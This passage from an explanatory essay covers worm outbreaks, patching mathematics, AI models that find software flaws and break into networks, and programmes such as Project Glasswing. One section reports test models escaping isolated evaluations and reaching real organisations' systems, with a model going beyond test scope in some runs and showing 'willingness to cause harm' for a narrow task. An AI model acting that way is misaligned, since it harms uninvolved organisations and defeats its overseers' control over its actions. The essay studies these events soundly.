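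Reacting quickly was not enough if some networks did not take part. In a simulation of Code Red with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day when three-quarters of all networks had filters around their customers. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the share infected below 5%. These filters worked better because large providers also carry other networks' traffic, so they protect many sites that have no filters of their own.

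But even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not reliably stop a worm ten times as fast as Code Red from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly the providers reacted. The filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

Such a small gap matters because infected computers, unlike most patients, do not recover on their own. Each one keeps trying to infect others until someone cleans it or switches it off, so partial measures that would end a disease epidemic only slow a worm. If filters had blocked 99% of Slammer's attempts, evenly across the internet, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 14 minutes, but it would still have infected half of its targets in just under four hours.

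Those four hours would have been valuable because people can do a lot in that time and almost nothing in two minutes. The simulations show that defenders need another measure alongside leaky filters to stop a worm, not that the filters are useless. They also use a 2001 map of the internet and assume that worms choose addresses at random, so the exact percentages do not apply to today's networks.

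A filter at one site also doesn't stop the worm from spreading elsewhere. At its peak, Slammer made 55 million infection attempts per second across about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so an average address received one every 78 seconds. A vulnerable machine that lost its protection for a few minutes would probably have been infected and started attacking others.

### WannaCry and the unregistered domain

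On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on infected computers and demanding payment to release them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, though it was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

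WannaCry took hours to spread, so people had time to act, but the NHS spent much of that time working out who was in charge. The first trusts reported problems in the late morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and decided at 6:45 pm that it would lead the response. It had a plan for such an attack, but nobody had rehearsed it locally. Many trusts that had escaped infection shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, which made it harder to reach them with advice, as had happened with the Morris worm in 1988.

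By then Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who publishes as MalwareTech, had already stopped the worm without realising it. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it. The worm was programmed to shut down if it got an answer. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins recalls that a colleague at first thought registering the address had caused the worm to lock files. He ran the worm on a test machine with and without access to the address and confirmed that the registration had done the opposite.

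Hutchins registered the address only partly by luck. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said that "to some degree we got lucky" (BuzzFeed News, *Words Of Praise But No Forgiveness For Hacker*), but Hutchins registered such addresses for a living, several thousand in the previous year, to track infected machines and warn their owners. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, argues that the practice was so common that somebody was bound to register this one. When a second version of the worm appeared with a different address, Check Point registered that one too, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017).

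Defenders were lucky that the worm's design let them stop it by registering an address. Researchers' habit of registering such addresses ensured that someone would find this weakness, but registration usually lets them count infections and seldom stops the infections. As MalwareTech warned the next day, the worm's creators could have removed the check and released the worm again.

The registration could not unlock files, but it gave those not yet infected a weekend to prepare. By Sunday evening, 44% of England's general practices had installed the fix that kept WannaCry out. Microsoft had released it for most versions of Windows in March, and the NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April. The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that the fix covered. Properly managed firewalls, which block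 unwanted connections from outside, would have protected even machines without the fix.

### NotPetya beyond Ukraine

NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, had no comparable switch that an outsider could use to stop it everywhere. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. It then spread through the internal networks of international companies with offices there, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no reliable way to recover their files even if they paid.

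NotPetya is estimated to have cost up to $10 billion worldwide, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims to the malware. One of the three was a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania (Good Morning America, 2020).

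Maersk's recovery also depended partly on luck. The company lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network, and rebuilt it from a copy in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. A planned offline backup would have served the same purpose.

The US government also blamed a state for WannaCry, as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reports. The two outbreaks of 2017 are therefore poor evidence of what a single actor can do, although the Morris worm and probably Slammer show that an outbreak can be started without a state. The 2017 outbreaks show that even a government may be unable to confine a worm to its intended target. Contagious pathogens have the same drawback.

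### Protection installed in advance

Since no human response was fast enough for Slammer, protection had to be in place on the machines before the worm arrived. An update is a local safeguard, but it also slows the worm for everyone else, because the remaining vulnerable machines are harder to find among all the addresses. The formula shows how much, if some of Slammer's 75,000 victims had installed Microsoft's fix and everything else had stayed the same:

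| Share with the fix | Vulnerable machines left | Doubling time | Time until half of those are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |

At 90%, the worm would still have spread before the network staff could react, because they needed up to an hour, but at 99% they would have had time to protect most of the few machines still at risk.

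Such levels were hard to reach while each owner had to act. In 1988 one computer maker needed about 12 versions of each fix for its different systems, and some customers never installed the fixes they received. Software companies later made protection the default. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall automatically and pressed users to accept automatic updates. From 2015, Windows 10 installed updates on home computers unless the owner took steps to delay them. Home routers also began to block unsolicited connections to the computers behind them. After the WannaCry worm attacked an outdated file-sharing service, Microsoft stopped including that service in new installations of Windows 10.

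Worms on the scale of Slammer became much rarer after the mid-2000s, probably in large part because of these changes. Criminals also found that they could earn more from infections that nobody noticed, so they had less reason to write worms that attracted attention. Even so, the Conficker worm infected millions of computers starting in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

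Some machines remain hard to update. NHS trusts could not install fixes themselves on scanners with an old version of Windows built in, so they had to wait for the manufacturer or disconnect the scanners. Companies also delay updates to check that they will not break anything, and they have some reason to. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, far more than Slammer had infected. The attackers behind NotPetya had used a trusted update to deliver the worm. A system that can protect millions of machines within hours can damage them just as fast, so its operators need to guard it closely and try each update on a small group of machines first.

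Automatic updates also depend on someone finding the flaw and writing a fix before an attacker uses it. Slammer's victims had six months to install the fix and WannaCry's had about two, but AI systems that find flaws quickly could leave defenders much less time.

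## AI systems that find software flaws and break into networks

Updates could keep out Slammer and WannaCry, but they cannot stop an attack that uses a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's developers and users. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. AI models can now find such flaws for both attackers and the companies that fix them.

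### When both sides search for the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this search as another contest over an attack surface, in which each flaw is one point. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws. The attacker spends $A$ units of effort looking for them and the defenders spend $D$, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defenders miss is

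$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \cdot \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The attacker's gain is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. With 10 flaws and 2 units of effort on each side, the attacker gains 1.6 flaws unknown to the defenders. The gain rises to 2.5 at 5 units each, then falls to 0.9 at 9 units and to zero at 10.

When attackers and defenders each search only a little for flaws, the attacker benefits because the two sides seldom find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders therefore achieve little by looking for flaws. A 2017 RAND study of how often people rediscover the same flaw supports that view, though not conclusively. The argument fails once defenders find most of the flaws, because few are then left for the attacker to find.

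The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that continued effort uncovers flaws at a constant rate until none remain. AI could make the first assumption false, because two people using the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws. If both sides found the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker would gain nothing instead of 2.5. But if the attacker had a better AI model that found those five and two more, the attacker would gain two. As the discoveries overlap more, the attacker's gain depends more on which side has the better AI model.

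Defence can still succeed when programmers keep adding new flaws. Suppose they add one every ten days, and each side takes 100 days on average to find any given flaw. The attacker will then know of five flaws, on average, that the defenders haven't found. If both sides become ten times faster, that average falls to 0.5.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so it is hard to tell how close defenders are to finding them all. In a contest that ended in August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA planted flaws in software to measure what share of them AI systems could find. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones across 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. If defenders found and fixed 86% of real flaws, an attacker searching independently could use only 14% of the flaws it found.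 But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

Defenders also have an advantage here that they lacked in the example of a thousand towns, because one fix can protect every copy of a program as long as the owners install it.

### Fixes that arrive too late

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and each owner has to install it. The formula can be extended to allow for this. If defenders fix only a share $p$ of the flaws they find before the attacker can use them, then for $A$ and $D$ up to $N$ the attacker keeps

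$$A\left(1 - \frac{pD}{N}\right)$$

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker keeps:

| Effort on each side | All fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | 50% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Defenders who find every flaw are still exposed if they can't fix them all in time. For example, if both sides find all ten flaws in a system and defenders fix 80% in time, the attacker can still use two. If defenders fix half or fewer in time, more searching by both sides never helps defenders.

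Even these figures are too favourable to the defenders, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a lone attacker finds one flaw, and the defenders find nine and fix 80% of them in time. By the formula, the attacker keeps about 0.3 flaws. If the attacker also learns about every flaw the defenders publish, the figure rises to 1.9, and nearly all of these are flaws the defenders found and published.

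Attackers now need much less time to exploit a published flaw. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws and their attack code, which found that the median time from publication to working attack code fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. The true fall is probably smaller, because the figures for recent years don't yet include attack code that takes years to appear. Much of the fall also came before AI agents could write such code.

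### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly the results have changed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

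On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a much harder network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had a deliberate weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

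| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, forming and testing hypotheses and building some of their own tools. AISI had expected the network to resist them for much longer.

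The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If the true rate were 78%, the model would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. Even 78% would be far above the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved on an easier network eight months earlier.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters most for the timing condition, because the test measured how long the attack took but not how soon defenders would notice it. An alert team could disconnect a machine well within five hours, whereas Slammer left people only a couple of minutes.

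Results are less extreme in tests on real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

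In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Low cost allows a single actor to attack many targets. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, while each of the 1,000 owners would need a good defence. Most people cannot use the Astra models this way, because the public versions have safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these safeguards cover only OpenAI's own models, and AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about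 as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Test models that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' computers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, each involving a different organisation, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems that summer.

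The test instructions in Anthropic's cases stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI allowed internet access on purpose, as it normally did then. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

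Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Advanced OpenAI models break into internet, hack other company without direction*, OpenAI concluded that developers must build stronger safeguards and defensive tools alongside advanced hacking abilities.

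These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the developers had disabled the safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Most of the models also used basic methods, so the break-ins partly reflect weak security at the organisations they entered. But no person had decided to attack those organisations. In the calculation for biological attacks, the first barrier was the intent to cause mass harm, which few people had. That barrier does not stop an AI system that causes harm while pursuing a task, and the threat of punishment can deter only the people who run the system.

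Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August. The company's first search had missed the records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of work and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such severe incidents were rare at this one company, but a response that begins seven months late could not stop a fast attack.

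### Record patching and a later rise in attacks

Software companies have used the new models to find and fix flaws in their own products. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Both figures come from Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

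Attacks did not at first rise in line with the number of flaws found. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching but no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials said experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had used AI agents designed for security testing against organisations in several sectors. They ran the agents on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

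The November findings are consistent with the earlier ones because the attackers used old weaknesses. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of flaw in these attacks and thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers have little need for rare zero-days while many organisations leave easier ways in. Agents search for these openings more thoroughly and cheaply than people do, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that nobody had noticed for years.

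These agents are also "noisy", meaning their activity is easy to detect, which helps defenders meet the timing condition. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. Its evidence also depends on organisations noticing an attack and recognising that AI was used, so it is least likely to include the quietest attacks.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI system gets clear feedback because it either gets into the target or fails. A defender may not be able to tell whether a change prevented an attack or nobody tried one.

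Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did to many businesses in 2024. Chismon therefore thinks that a person must consider each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

This argument applies much more to organisations defending live networks than to companies that write software. A company can try a fix on a copy of its program, run thousands of automatic tests and start again if something breaks. Its AI system therefore gets almost as clear a signal of success or failure as an attacker's does, which may help explain why patching rose so quickly. Installing the fix is slower, because a hospital or factory has to do it without interrupting its work.

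Trials in which AI agents attack and defend the same kinds of machine support this distinction. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops such agents, cites 23 contests in 2025 in which defending agents succeeded at patching in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers counted only patches that kept the service running, and to 15.2% when the defenders also had to keep out every intruder.

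Neither of the stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. With so few contests, the trials could easily have failed to detect a real advantage for either side. The models were also about a year older than those AISI tested on Zero Energy. The trials are therefore better evidence that keeping a service running makes defence harder than they are evidence of which side would win now.

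Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC also gives organisations a way to judge which defensive actions they can safely automate, based on how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the results are. By most of these criteria, disconnecting one office laptop would be much safer to automate than changing the controls of a power station.

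### Organisations that patch slowly

When fixes are released faster, organisations that are slow to install them can temporarily become less safe. The average number of published flaws still open on an organisation's systems is the number published per day multiplied by the average number of days it takes to install the fixes. If one relevant flaw is published a day and the delay is 30 days, an average of 30 are open. If AI raises the rate to ten a day and the delay stays the same, 300 are open. To get back to 30, the organisation would have to cut its average delay to three days.

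Only some of those flaws would be useful to an attacker, and one update often fixes many of them. But the calculation shows how software can improve while some of its users become easier to attack. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Most owners took far longer than that to patch during the Code Red outbreak. Some organisations, such as the NHS trusts with old scanners, could not install fixes themselves.

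Being small or obscure used to give some protection to organisations that were slow to fix flaws, because attackers had time to check only some targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 organisations have left an easy way in. A person with time to check ten at random will find 0.5 of them on average, while an AI agent that is cheap enough to run on all 1,000 may find all 50. Reducing exposure to the internet helps because it leaves the agent fewer points to attack, and unlike an update, it also works against flaws nobody has found yet.

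Regulation is also designed for a slower pace. The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with software, apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must assess a product when they put it on sale, and again only if they substantially modify it. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a product can pass this check and become easy to attack a week later because AI agents have found flaws it already had.

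He proposes continuous checks by AI agents, which his company would be well placed to sell. His criticism of one-off checks is still sound, though the Act also requires manufacturers to fix flaws without delay throughout a support period. The protection this gives people depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

### How much physical harm hacking can do

Hacking has caused far more financial damage than loss of life. NotPetya cost far more than the Belfer Center's financial threshold for a major event, but no known cyberattack has directly killed people on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack or the Oklahoma City bombing.

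The clearest evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, public insurance mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. These patients died because their care got worse, so the deaths can be detected only statistically. The true total could be higher because the study left out everyone without Medicare.

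Some attacks have damaged or shut down physical equipment. By most estimates, Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. States were behind both operations, which required long preparation and detailed knowledge of the targets.

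The need to study each plant separately has protected infrastructure, because equipment varies between plants and a method that works at one may fail at the next. AI could weaken this protection by reducing the work this takes. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested in April solved the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it. Solving a simulation is still far from causing lasting damage at a real plant, where staff can intervene and some safety devices, such as mechanical pressure valves, do not depend on software.

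Accidental power cuts suggest what a successful attack on a grid might do. A grid failure in April 2025 cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, and reports at the time linked fewer than a dozen deaths to it. Most customers had electricity again within a day. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of people in Texas lost power, many for days in freezing weather. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though not all resulted from the power cuts.

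A power cut would probably have to last for weeks over a large area to kill many thousands of people, as water, heating, medicine and food supplies failed. To cause this, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to obtain, or keep disrupting repairs at many sites. Defenders would notice the loss of power at once and have days to prevent most of the deaths, much longer than they have against sarin or a nuclear warhead. The extra time helps only if they can repair the grid or bring in enough supplies.

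The motives of most hackers also limit the danger. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Criminals who want a ransom have little to gain from mass death, and states have to fear retaliation. Even so, the agency says in *Cyber chief* that it expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

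The evidence so far suggests that hacking alone is much less likely to cause mass death than a contagious pathogen. Hacking could be more dangerous as a way to obtain other weapons. For example, a thief could steal the weights of a leading AI model and use the model to help develop a biological weapon.

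## Delaying access so that defenders can prepare

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find software flaws, so it matters who gets it first. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argued that society should make better use of the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. She calls this time an adaptation buffer.

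### Why a permanent ban gets harder to enforce

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers. Toner agrees that some people would use AI to attempt massive attacks, that existing defences could not reliably stop them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thinks a permanent ban would fail because costs fall.

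Each new leading model tends to cost more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. In an early example from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion at first would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. A government can watch the few companies able to spend $1 billion, but too many people have $100,000 for it to watch them all.

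Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become both more intrusive and less effective. She is more hopeful about using export controls on chips to limit who can build the most advanced models, since those still need enormous computing clusters.

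### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the models as given and acts on the other three:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example through DNA-synthesis screening or the threat of punishment.
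- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed, as a software fix does.
- Remedy limits the damage after an initial success, for example through backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

Remedies work best when irreversible harm takes a long time to occur. They could save many lives after an attack on a power grid, but very few after a nuclear explosion in a city. They also take preparation, such as buying spare transformers.

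The buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish their work before it ends:

$$T_{\text{buffer}} > T_{\text{build}} + T_{\text{install}}$$

Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time to prepare. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, and researchers can forecast it clearly enough for defenders to start before anyone demonstrates it.

### About six months

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are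 doubling every six months* reports another estimate of 5.7 months.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large gains closed models made in April 2026.

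Once an open model catches up, it can be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

Six months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the buffer, or up to a year for attackers who want to run the model at home. Defences differ enormously in whether they fit:

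| Defence | Time to build | Time to install | Does it fit into six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for one software flaw | About two weeks | Days to months | Usually, if someone is available to write it |
| New cryptographic standard | About eight years for the first post-quantum standards | Government deadlines run to 2035 | No |
| Germicidal light in shared buildings | A five-year research programme began in 2025 | Probably years more | No |

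Defenders can meet the condition for the last two only by starting years before the AI capability appears. In cryptography they did start early, because researchers feared that quantum computers would one day break the methods that protect the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, as *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) recounts in part. When AI threatened the old methods sooner than quantum computers did, the replacements already existed.

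### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them time to prepare. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The programme started with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

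The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, explains that finding flaws had become easy and that checking, reporting and fixing them was now the hard part.

This was clearest in open-source software, which companies all over the world use but volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as real and serious, which suggests that about 3,900 of the 6,202 were too. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not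 keep up.

Maintainers fixed 75 flaws in roughly the first six weeks, or about 12 a week, but fixing 3,900 in six months would take 150 a week. The early rate makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and they sometimes fix one without announcing it. But the backlog was still large in June, when Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic's average of two weeks per fix may be too low, because an average taken so early leaves out the flaws that will take longest to fix.

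Companies fixed their own code much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model that was already public. They had paid staff and did not need to persuade volunteers to accept their fixes. Paying open-source maintainers, or lending them engineers, might therefore help more than giving them a better model for finding flaws.

Comparable capability spread quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was already level with Mythos Preview on at least one test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could still control who used it and how. By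 Epoch AI's October figure, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was roughly as capable as closed models had been in early spring, around or shortly before the launch of Glasswing.

With GLM-5.3, attackers could also use a security fix to build an attack before users receive the update. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. In tests by Epoch AI, the model turned these published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers could deny attackers this early access by keeping a fix private until the update is ready.

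Glasswing gave the makers of widely used software a useful head start of roughly half a year. The open-source backlog shows that much of the benefit depended on people outside the programme. It is hard to know how many attacks the programme prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

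Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. It also lets a computer check that a software update comes from the company that made the software. If an attacker could forge this proof of origin, a false update might reach millions of machines.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

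Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, and the companies saw no immediate danger to the public. They had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

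Outsiders had learned of the problem three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the discovery affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key methods.

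The government also tried to delay the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. According to the article's text, which interstice (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong, the companies had been telling the NSA since the summer that progress was unexpectedly fast. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. The joint statement of 5 December announced no pause.

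Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

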